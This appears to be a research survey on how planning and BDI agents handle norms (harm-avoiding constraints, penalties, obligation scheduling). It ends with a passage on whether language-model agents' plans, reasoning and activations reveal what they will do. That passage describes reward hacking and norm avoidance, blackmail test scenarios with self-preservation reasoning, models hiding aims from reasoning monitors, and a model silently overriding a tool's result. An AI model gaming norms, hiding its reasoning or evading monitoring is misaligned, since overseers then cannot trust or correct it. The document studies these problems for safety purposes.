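A planner uses an effect model to predict the state after each action. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) showed how a planner could use these predictions to avoid causing harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable documents that it has not backed up.

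They defined two constraints, called dont-disturb and restore. To define dont-disturb, let C be a condition to protect, W₀ the state when the agent receives its command, and Wⱼ the state after the plan's jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every action j and every object to which C could apply:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

To protect the documents, C could be "file f is on tape or still exists". The agent may then delete a file only if a copy is on tape.

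The definition compares each state with the starting state, so the agent need not correct violations that were already there. If certain files should be unreadable to others and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave it that way. For the same reason, an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints, unlike ordinary norms, can never conflict with one another. However, they can only forbid changes, so they cannot express an obligation such as cleaning the floor at 8:00.

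Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose it considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. The deletion would violate the constraint, so the planner tries four repairs:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it. This fails because paper.tex exists.
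2. **Confront.** If the action has the harmful effect only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
3. **Evade.** The planner can make the constraint hold in another way, in this case by adding a step that copies paper.tex to tape.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can reject the action and look for another way to free up space.

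By evading, the planner automatically inserts the missing backup in the right place, which a programmer has to do by hand in Winikoff and colleagues' method. If the agent finds no safe plan, it has to refuse the user's request, because dont-disturb takes priority over commands.

The restore constraint is weaker. It allows the agent to disturb a condition while it works, provided that the condition holds again at the end. With G as the user's goal and Wₙ as the final state, a plan satisfies restore(C) under this rule:

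if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ or G requires C to be false

For example, an agent that has to print a compressed file must uncompress it first. The planner first ignores tidiness and finds the plan "uncompress, print". It then checks the plan's actions, detects that uncompressing the file disturbs a condition it should restore, and adds the goal of compressing the file again. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and keeps the plan, since the user's command takes priority over tidiness.

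This two-stage procedure can leave a mess that the agent could have avoided. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a mess that nobody can clean up, the planner may choose the messy one in the first stage, before it considers tidiness. Weld and Etzioni report that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, partly, they say, because most actions in file systems and kitchens are reversible. The problem would be more serious for an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

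Their evidence is an analysis of the algorithm, without measurements. Testing one action takes a manageable amount of time, which grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. They found it harder to estimate how many more plans the planner would have to examine. Constraints can speed up the search by ruling out options, but can also force it to look much deeper for a safe plan, or even go on forever.

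### Norms as constraints or costs in a search

Weld and Etzioni's constraints apply throughout a plan, whereas many norms start and stop applying along the way. In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) translates such norms into temporal logic formulas. A planner can treat these as constraints on the path of states that a plan goes through, or they can become part of the planning domain, which describes the available actions and their effects. Panagiotidi demonstrates the approach on a scenario based on traffic laws and connects it to an existing BDI system, 2APL.

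In *Planning in a Normative System*, Krzisch and Meneguzzi describe a related planner, built by Panagiotidi and colleagues, that uses a special action to check every norm after each ordinary step. Existing planners can run this check because it is an action in PDDL, the standard planning language. But it has to go through every combination of objects to which a norm could apply. A norm with three variables has 1,000 combinations in a world of ten objects and a million with a hundred objects. Krzisch and Meneguzzi therefore consider this approach feasible only for small problems.

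They built their own planners for two types of norm. A conditional norm requires or prohibits an action in a given situation (it might prohibit driving while drunk), so the planner can check it in a single state. A path norm applies to the whole sequence of states, for example by requiring that a condition hold at most once.

A planner can treat a norm as a constraint or as a cost. Suppose the norm forbids drunk driving, and an agent that is drunk in a bar wants to get home by car. The shortest plan is to leave the bar and drive. If the norm is a constraint, the planner rejects this plan and finds a longer one in which the agent leaves the bar, sleeps until sober and then drives. If the norm is a cost and each action costs 1, the drunk plan costs 2 plus the penalty, while the sober plan costs 3. The planner chooses the sober plan only if the penalty is greater than 1.

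Path norms make it harder to decide when to discard a partial plan. If a condition may hold at most once and has already held twice, no later step can repair the violation, so a planner looking for compliant plans can discard that plan immediately. If a condition must hold at some point and hasn't yet, a later step may still satisfy it, so the planner keeps the partial plan but doesn't accept it as finished. A planner that treats norms as costs adds the penalty for an irreparable violation immediately, but adds the penalty for an unmet requirement only once the plan reaches its goal.

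Krzisch and Meneguzzi tested two search methods. Forward search starts from the current state and always extends the lowest-cost partial plan. Graphplan, an established planning algorithm, maps which facts and actions are possible at each stage and then searches backward from the goal. They wrote a simple version of Graphplan that finds complete plans and then discards those that violate a norm, and an improved version that abandons a partial plan as soon as it violates one.

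The problems grew steadily in complexity and number of norms. With conditional norms in blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, all the planners except the improved Graphplan ran out of time or memory around the fiftieth of 100 problems. In the drink-driving world, forward search was faster than both versions of Graphplan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that blocksworld offers more actions the agent can carry out in parallel, which suits Graphplan, or that the drink-driving problems were easier. They did not extend the improved Graphplan to path norms, because a backward search has only partial information about each state. The simple version of Graphplan could solve only small blocksworld problems with path norms, so forward search was more practical there. These are toy problems, and the planners ranked differently in the two worlds, so the results are little guide to how long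 a norm-aware planner would take on a real task.

The definition of an obligation in this system can also have odd results. Krzisch and Meneguzzi give the example of a norm that obliges an agent in England to drive on the left. Under their definition, an agent violates an obligation if it does anything other than the required action while the obligation applies, so an agent that falls asleep in England would violate the traffic rule. Oren and colleagues' definition suits this example better. In their system, an obligation specifies how the agent must perform an action if it performs it at all, but cannot require the agent to act.

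In *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues use answer set programming to generate the possible plans for an agent that has several goals and whose actions take time. They score each plan as the value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates.

Their example is an employee with three goals: to earn a certificate by taking a test, to submit some marking, and to go on strike. The marking has to be done at the office, and a striker must stay away from the office and from company meetings. The employee can take the test only if the company pays the fee, and must then attend a meeting on its behalf or incur a penalty of 4. The best plan depends on how much the goals are worth:

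| Value of certificate, marking and strike | Best plan | Meeting norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3 and 9 | Earn the certificate and strike | Violated | 8 + 9 − 4 = 13 |
| 5, 7 and 7 | Earn the certificate and submit the marking | Followed | 5 + 7 = 12 |

With the values 8, 3 and 9, the best plan that follows the norm scores 11, for the certificate and the marking. If the norm were a constraint, the planner would return that plan. If breaking the norm only lowered a plan's score, the penalty would have to be above 6 to produce the same result. The example shows how the scoring works, but Shams and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear how large a problem the method can handle.

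### Dependence on the effect model

Editing the plan library prevents the agent from adopting any plan that the program identifies as forbidden. A sound norm-aware planner returns only plans that comply with the norms according to its model of the actions' effects. Both guarantees therefore depend on someone having described the agent's actions correctly.

Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has predictable effects. Each action's description must also list every fact that the action changes. If a programmer forgot to specify that editing a file makes its tape copy out of date, the planner would still treat the file as backed up, and could produce a plan that satisfies dont-disturb but deletes the only current version.

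The compliant plan in Shams and colleagues' example has a flaw of this type. The meeting starts at time 3 and lasts two units, while the test starts at time 4 and lasts one, so the employee takes the test during the meeting. The planner allows two actions to overlap unless their preconditions or effects contradict each other, and the model has no rule that a person can't be in two places at once. The plan therefore fulfils the meeting norm according to the model, though the company might disagree.

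Even a correct model can become outdated while the agent is acting. Dont-disturb protects a file only if the file existed or was on tape when the agent received its command. If a colleague saves a new document a minute later, dont-disturb does not protect it. Shams and colleagues have their agent carry out its chosen plan to the end, and leave revising the plan when circumstances change to future work.

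A planner may also find a plan that follows the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose. If the cleaning robot must stay out of any room with a "classified" sign on the door but can take down signs, it can remove the sign and enter without breaking the norm. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies a similar problem, called norm avoidance, in agents that learn by trial and error, and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn its reward. An agent with a plan library is less likely to get around a norm this way because it mostly follows action sequences that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a planner tries any combination of actions that the effect model allows.

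A language-model agent has no plan library to edit. Developers could have a planner choose the agent's steps instead, but they would first need a formal description of what each tool does. That is feasible for a tool that only cancels reservations, but a tool that runs any command the model writes has no fixed list of effects to describe.

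## Deciding whether to comply when a rule and a goal conflict

Sometimes an agent can reach its goal only by violating a norm. Weld and Etzioni's agent refuses a request it can't carry out without causing harm, whereas the employee in Shams and colleagues' example skips a company meeting and accepts the penalty. Researchers disagree about which of these behaviors designers should aim for.

### The dispute over norms that an agent can break

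The argument for making violations impossible is that nothing else guarantees compliance. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes enforcement as a reaction to violations that a monitor has detected, so an agent isn't punished for violations the monitor misses. Even when a fine is certain, it doesn't restore a file the agent has deleted.

The opposing argument is that rules can't foresee every case. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A car that cannot break the limit could not speed to a hospital. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) also mentions the possible loss of autonomy. In practice, regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*.

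In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) argued that an autonomous agent may have a desire that is stronger than an obligation, and that obligations can also conflict with each other. For example, an agent with duties to be honest and polite has to drop one of them when the honest answer is rude. Their paper responded to the view that a program should never break a rule, just as it should never crash.

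With regimentation, the designer could write exceptions into the norm, so that the speed limit lapses in an emergency. This covers only the exceptions the designer thinks of, and the agent still has to recognize an emergency. If it can mistake ordinary haste for one, regimentation no longer guarantees that it will obey the limit when it should. Whether to regiment a norm therefore depends largely on how bad a single violation would be and how completely the designer can list the exceptions.

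### A fixed order between duties and desires

The BOID architecture is named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a list of if-then rules. The agent starts with what it observes and builds a set of statements by applying the rules one at a time. It can apply a rule if the rule's condition is already in the set and its conclusion contradicts nothing there. A statement that enters early blocks later statements that contradict it, so the order in which the agent consults the components settles the conflicts. When no rule adds anything new, a planner looks for actions that would bring about the result.

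In one example, an employee intends to go to a conference. Anyone who goes is obliged not to spend too much, the employee wants a good hotel, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent first adds its belief about the flight and then its intention to attend. If it considers obligations next, it adds that it must not overspend, infers that it needs a cheap hotel, and can no longer add the good one. If it considers desires next, it adds the good hotel and gives up on keeping costs down. Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if it puts obligations before desires and selfish if it does the reverse.

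Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that start with beliefs. An agent that put desires before beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. For example, it might plan a long vacation even though it believes it can't get time off work.

Where an agent ranks its intentions also affects whether it complies. An agent that ranks intentions above obligations, and obligations above desires, counts as social. But if it has decided to go to the cinema and then acquires a duty to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider.

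These agent types rank whole categories, such as obligations and desires, which makes them easy to describe but crude. A social agent puts even a trivial obligation ahead of its most important desire, regardless of the size of the sanction.

Settling conflicts one at a time can also go wrong. In Dignum and colleagues' example, Al must tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do a task he promised him. Suppose Al has also promised Chris a task that is incompatible with Bob's. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable. Al should consider the duty to warn before choosing between the tasks, even though it doesn't apply until he has decided not to do Bob's. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete outcomes and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list ways to make the selection, including at random, and say that all of them have drawbacks.

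Meneguzzi and colleagues report that few practical systems have used BOID, because it lacks robust implementations, can require too much computation, and makes it hard for designers to see how large sets of rules will interact. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) returned to the architecture in *BOID*, as part of a project to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting and prioritizing goals.

### Choosing which deadline to miss

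Alechina and colleagues rank individual goals and sanctions instead of whole categories. In their programming language, N-2APL, a conditional obligation has four parts:

⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩

If condition c holds, agent ι must bring about state o before deadline d, or the organization that issued the norm imposes sanction s. For the conference reviewer, o is the review having been submitted and s is being blacklisted. A prohibition is written with F instead of O, and with a forbidden state p instead of o.

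The organization checks each norm's condition and sends the agent only the norms that already apply. The agent adds each obligation to its goals, with a priority that reflects how much it wants to avoid the sanction. For example, it returns a review to stay off a blacklist, not because it values reviews. For a prohibition, the agent tests whether the forbidden state p is among the effects of its plan π (p ∈ effects(π)). If it is, and avoiding the sanction matters more than the plan's goal, the agent drops the plan.

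Obligations also compete for time. A set of plans is feasible if every plan can finish by its deadline and no two plans that need the agent's undivided attention overlap. The deadline condition for a plan π is:

ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π)

Here ne is when the plan will next run, et is its total running time, ex is how long it has already run, and dl is its deadline. Suppose the reviewer has to deal with a family emergency and write two reviews, has started none of these tasks, and can do only one at a time.

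| Task | Priority | Duration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Highest | 3 hours | Hour 4 |
| Review 2 | Second, because it carries the heavier sanction | 2 hours | Hour 6 |
| Review 1 | Lowest | 2 hours | Hour 5 |

The scheduler goes through the tasks in order of priority, and arranges the ones it accepts in order of deadline:

1. It schedules the emergency from hour 0 to hour 3, which meets the deadline at hour 4.
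2. It schedules review 2 from hour 3 to hour 5, which meets the deadline at hour 6.
3. It tries to put review 1 before review 2, because review 1 is due sooner. Review 2 would then run from hour 5 to hour 7 and miss its deadline, so the scheduler rejects review 1.

The agent drops review 1 and accepts the sanction. It could not finish all three tasks in any order, since together they take seven hours and the last deadline is at hour 6. If the agent had done whatever was due next, it would have finished review 1 and incurred the heavier sanction for missing review 2.

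This procedure requires ordinal priorities, so a higher-ranked task outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones. The scheduler can then go down the list once without dropping a task it has already accepted. If priorities could be added together, several small tasks might outweigh a large one, and the agent would have to compare combinations of tasks. Alechina and colleagues show that finding the best combination is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. No known method solves every large case of it quickly. The time N-2APL's scheduler needs grows only with the square of the number of plans.

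But an ordinal ranking can lead to poor choices. Suppose the top task took five hours, was due at hour 5 and mattered only slightly more than either review. The agent would do that task and drop both reviews, although it could have finished both in four hours. The test for prohibitions has a similar weakness. It compares the plan's goal only with the most serious ban the plan breaks, so a plan that breaks ten minor bans passes as easily as one that breaks a single minor ban.

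Alechina and colleagues prove that their scheduler works as intended, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must know in advance how long each plan will take, and prohibitions must never expire. If a prohibition could end at a set time, the agent might make a plan acceptable by delaying it, and the scheduling problem would again become intractable. Deadlines are also strict, so the agent abandons a review that would be late, even though many conferences would prefer a late review to none.

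*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes N-2APL's norms as quite simple, partly because they have no activation condition. The organization decides when a norm applies, so the agent cannot foresee that a step in its own plan will activate one.

### Simulating a plan to find the violations

Meneguzzi and colleagues' system, ν-BDI, can detect this in advance because it simulates each plan before the agent adopts it. It computes what the agent would believe after the first action, updates the norms to match those beliefs, and repeats this for each later action. It also records which norms the plan fulfills and which it violates.

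In the flood example, area 1 is at high risk and areas 2 to 5 are not. The plan sends the residents to one of these other areas and brings in crews from another with a higher number, so there are six ways to fill in the areas. In option 1, the residents go to area 2 and the crews come from area 3:

1. **Isolate area 1.** This makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the ban on evacuating anyone to area 2.
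2. **Evacuate the residents to area 2.** This violates the ban. Area 1 is now clear of people, which activates the obligation to send crews from area 2, 3 or 4.
3. **Send crews from area 3.** This fulfills the obligation. Area 1 is now secure and area 2 is safe again, so both norms expire.

ν-BDI simulates the other options in the same way and scores each one by subtracting the number of violations from the number of norms fulfilled.

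| Option | Residents go to | Crews come from | Ban on evacuating to area 2 | Obligation to send crews from nearby | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 3 | Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 4 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 5 | Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
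| 6 | Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

Option 4 is the best choice. Options 3, 5 and 6 violate the obligation because crews from area 5 also secure area 1, and the obligation then expires before any crew comes from a permitted area.

The full formula also includes the value of the plan's goal:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfillment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

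The agent can therefore knowingly break a norm. If areas 3 and 4 had no room for evacuees, only options 1 to 3 would remain, and the agent would choose option 1 or 2 despite the ban. A designer who wants strict compliance can set the base utility and the fulfillment weight to zero and have the agent discard every plan with a negative score. A less strict approach is to limit the number of violations a plan may contain.

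In this simple form, every violation has the same weight. Option 1 moves residents into an unsafe area and option 5 brings crews from one area too far away, yet both score 0. Few emergency planners would consider them equally good.

Equal weights would also be a problem for duties that arise from a violation. An agent that rode without a ticket and then paid the fine would lose one point and gain one, as if it had done nothing wrong. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest giving such duties a small positive utility, so that paying the fine makes up for only part of the violation. They tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and report that the extra computation was reasonable.

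### Choosing between complying and violating as plans

In a 2026 method by Winikoff and colleagues, the agent chooses between plans for complying with a norm and plans for violating it in the same way it chooses between plans for any other goal. The method does not require a single score.

To guide the choice, the programmer labels each plan with its relevant features, such as "fast", "sustainable" or "high cost", and states which combinations of features the agent prefers. The agent may choose any applicable plan, provided it does not prefer another applicable plan. The preferences may leave some plans unranked, but they must not be circular.

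In the commuting example, the agent prefers faster ways of getting to work and, among equally fast ones, the cheapest. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, which puts public transport level with driving. Driving costs 2 units, ride-sharing 3 and a train ticket 1. Riding without a ticket costs 1.5, an estimate based on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught.

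The agent also multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor that represents its attitude to paying for public services. A low factor means that it pays willingly. Four of the tested cases were:

| Situation | Factor | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Has a car and does not value sustainability | Irrelevant | Drives |
| Has no car and values sustainability | 0.5 | Takes the train and buys a ticket |
| Has no car and values sustainability | 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
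| Has a car, values sustainability, and driving is unusually cheap | 1 | Drives |

In the second case, the agent treats the ticket as costing 0.5, which is less than the expected fine. In the third, it treats the ticket as costing 2, so it prefers to risk the fine. In the last case, the norm leads the agent to drive instead of taking the train. The train would be cheaper without the norm, but driving costs less than either the ticket or the expected fine.

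The agent can also reconsider whether to comply with a norm when a plan fails. Suppose staff may work from home at most three days a week, and the agent has already used all three. It sets out for the office, but the trip fails and it is now running late for a meeting. It ranks being on time above the limit, so it works from home after all.

Designers can add norms without rewriting much of the program. To add a rule that passengers with discounted tickets must carry proof of entitlement, Winikoff and colleagues added a set of plans that included two ways to violate it: travelling with no ticket, or with a discounted ticket but no proof. They had to change only the link to the norms and the definition of a passenger in the existing code.

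These cases show that the mechanism can produce each kind of behavior, but the researchers chose the costs and preferences themselves. The plan for riding without a ticket lists a loss of reputation, but that label has no effect because the preferences compare only speed and cost. An agent would need another rule to take reputation into account.

### Graded penalties and absolute limits

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) gives each rule its own penalty. It builds on a 2023 system by Harders and Inclezan, in which an agent in "risky" mode ignored the rules and chose the plan with the fewest steps. That system treated driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone as no worse than driving at 45.

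In the newer system, the penalty for speeding is 1 to 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. The penalty is 2 points for rolling through a stop sign and 3 for entering a street marked "Do not enter". The program adds up the points for a whole plan. It also records which rule the agent broke at each step to help a supervisor understand the choice.

The agent has two modes. In an emergency it minimizes travel time and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast plans. Otherwise it minimizes penalties first and time second. For one trip across a map of 14 locations, the two modes gave these plans:

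| Mode | Plan | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Enters a "Do not enter" street and speeds on all four stretches of road | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | Takes a longer route and stops for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

Every stretch in the emergency plan is at least 20 mph over the limit, so each gets the maximum penalty of 3 points, and driving even faster would not increase it. Tummala and Inclezan chose this scale only as an illustration and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values.

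The planner returns to regimentation for rules that protect people. Failing to stop for pedestrians or a school bus carries a special high penalty, such as 50 points, and the planner rejects any plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. If every available plan might hurt someone, as in the trolley problem, designers can replace this absolute limit with an instruction to minimize such violations before considering anything else.

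In one test, pedestrians were crossing at a junction on the agent's route. The 2023 system drove through without stopping. The newer agent stopped, but it approached the junction at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone, because the absolute limit covers failing to stop, while speeding near pedestrians counts as an ordinary violation. A hard limit protects people only from the actions its author has listed.

The added detail also takes time to compute. In a simpler test world of nine rooms, the new system found each plan in under half a second, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the older one. In the traffic world, though, it needed about 4 to 6 seconds when the agent could choose among six speeds, and 13 to 19 seconds in harder scenarios with eleven speeds. The older system took less than 2 seconds in every traffic scenario, but it ignored differences in speed. A real city has far more than the traffic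 world's 14 locations, so the method would need to become much faster before a car could use it.

A human controller selects the mode in advance, and the agent does not judge for itself whether it faces an emergency. If the controller leaves the emergency mode on by mistake, the agent will break any rule outside the absolute limit whenever doing so saves time.

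## What can stand in for an intention in a language-model agent

A language-model agent stores no adopted plans that a program could examine. A developer who wants to constrain it the way one constrains a BDI agent therefore has to find something else that shows in advance what it will do.

### What an intention does

Bratman held that an intention differs from a desire in how it shapes later reasoning. Suppose a commuter decides in the evening to take the 8:15 train the next morning. She now has to work out things like how to get a ticket and when to leave home. She turns down an 8:30 breakfast meeting because it conflicts with her plan. She also doesn't compare the train with the car again every time she looks at the clock, although she would reconsider if the line closed. Merely wanting to take the train would have none of these effects, since she could want to drive as well.

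BDI agents reproduce much of this. When a step in an agent's plan is itself a goal, the agent has to work out how to achieve it. The sequencing agent in OASIS keeps to its landing schedule until certain conditions change.

A plan in a language model's prompt has similar effects, but less reliably. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to repair bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They ran four older models with this plan, without it, and with six variations.

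The agents treated the phases as problems to solve. To reproduce a bug, for example, they worked out what test to write and ran it. But the plan did not reliably exclude other options. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch ahead of the reproduction test in the plan, Devstral-small, a small coding model, still wrote the test first. They also suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the prompt. When they repeated the plan every five steps, DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, and all four models fixed more bugs.

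People also abandon plans they really had, so a tendency to stick to a plan may be enough to say that an agent has an intention. A checker needs the agent to follow its plans more reliably than that, because approving a plan gives little assurance about what the agent will do if it often does something else.

### Definitions that need no stored plan

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention without referring to any stored item. In their basic definition, an agent intends to cause outcome o with action a if this holds for another action a′:

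if a′ were also certain to cause o, a′ would be just as good for the agent

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could get the money by doing nothing, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will. By the same test, an agent intends the necessary means to its goal. If a robot can fetch coffee only by acquiring beans and preventing people from switching it off, it intends to do both.

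Some actions have several reasons, none sufficient alone. Someone might donate to charity only because it both helps people and reduces their taxes. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that together would make the other action just as good, and the set must contain no unnecessary outcomes.

An observer can test for intention in this sense by changing the situation and watching whether the agent's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent adapts optimally to every such change. Language models adapt less consistently, so the test may produce wrong results for them. The formal definition also covers only a single decision, whereas a language-model agent may make hundreds.

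Shanahan warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends". On a skeptical view like this, "the agent intends to issue a refund" is at most a convenient description of the agent's behavior. Ward and colleagues respond to Shanahan's warning that a testable definition avoids the problem by giving "intends" a precise meaning.

Bratman's account is mainly about plans for the future, while Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent performs an action, which they explicitly distinguish from intentions for the future. A language-model agent could intend the outcome of its current tool call by their definition without having a settled plan for the next ten. Someone who wants to check in advance whether the agent will follow a norm needs evidence about those later calls, whether or not that evidence should be called an intention.

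### The written plan

Many agents write a plan or to-do list before they start, as Codex can with its planning tool. A program can read the list, but the agent may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on plans they wrote themselves. The share of runs that carried out the steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures are rough, because on a sample of runs the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human judges, who agreed only slightly more with each other.

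An agent's actions can also match its plan when the plan didn't cause them, so a match is weak evidence that it did. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs, with some other steps in between, probably because it had learned this routine in training.

The other variations provide better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did with no plan, so the shortened plan influenced them even though they did not stop writing such tests. A plan can also affect an agent that does not follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, yet its success rate was substantially lower without the plan.

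This is a problem for norms because a checker that reads a plan looks for forbidden steps in it. An agent may write a reproduction test even if its plan doesn't mention one, and it could likewise take a forbidden step that its plan doesn't mention.

### The reasoning text

Before requesting a tool call, a model often writes out its reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied at what point in this reasoning the action becomes settled. An openly available model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a grid, collecting a key and passing through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately.

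The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. At the last point tested, the forced choice matched the actual move in every case.

The finished reasoning therefore predicts the next action very well, at least when the same model interprets it. A person or program reading the text sees the decision later than the model's preference settles. In the 753 cases where the text explicitly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

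The text could still be a report of a choice that the model makes in some other way. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), a paper on auditing agents' reasoning, notes that an agent's plans and its explanations for using tools may be plausible justifications produced after the fact. Researchers test whether the text has a causal effect by changing it and observing what the agent does. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text.

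Editing a single fact in an agent's reasoning affects its action less than swapping the whole reasoning text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changed a log file's status in the reasoning from locked to unlocked, which made the command to move the file more likely. On a logarithmic scale, this increase was 28% of the effect of a whole-text swap in one small model and 23% in another. In one run, the edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent didn't move it. The action seems to depend more on the conclusions in the text than on the individual facts.

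However, artificial edits may understate the text's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes test scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to the model's reasoning had little effect on how often it did so. When the model instead generated a different sentence at the same point, the effects were much larger, and for some sentences the rate fell to zero. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect with either method. A sentence that sounds like a motive may therefore not lead to the action, which makes it harder to infer an agent's aims from its reasoning.

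A model may also leave an aim out of its reasoning or disguise it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

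A model's written reasoning can probably stand in for an intention. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models solved problems better without written reasoning after better initial training and some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase its control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

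The newest models already show signs of this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A more immediate difficulty is that developers who use Codex cannot read the full reasoning.

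### The model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from these numbers. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, probes applied before the agent's reasoning always correctly identified whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations they weren't trained on. After the reasoning, their accuracy was about 89%.

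But the agent did not always act on this information. Okcu and colleagues used the probes to estimate what the agent believed about its situation, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible situation. They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the chosen move

For example, if moving right had an expected value of 0.9 and the agent moved up, which had a value of 0.4, the gap would be 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the inferred values. But in three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and still tried to move that way. Editing the activations directly also gave the researchers only limited control over the agent's moves, so the information a probe can read may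 not be what drives the action.

A probe answers only the question its designers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead translate activations into ordinary text. They start with two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation h, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training makes the reconstruction as close to the original as possible by minimizing this quantity:

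loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The resulting systems capture 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0%.

The researchers tested the method on a rhyming couplet by Claude Opus 4.6. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The model had therefore represented a plan before writing it, and changing that representation changed the result. But the plan covered only one line of verse, far less than a series of tool calls.

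In another test, the model had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An independent method supported this explanation. Someone who saw only the tool call and the answer could not have told why the model's answer differed from the program's.

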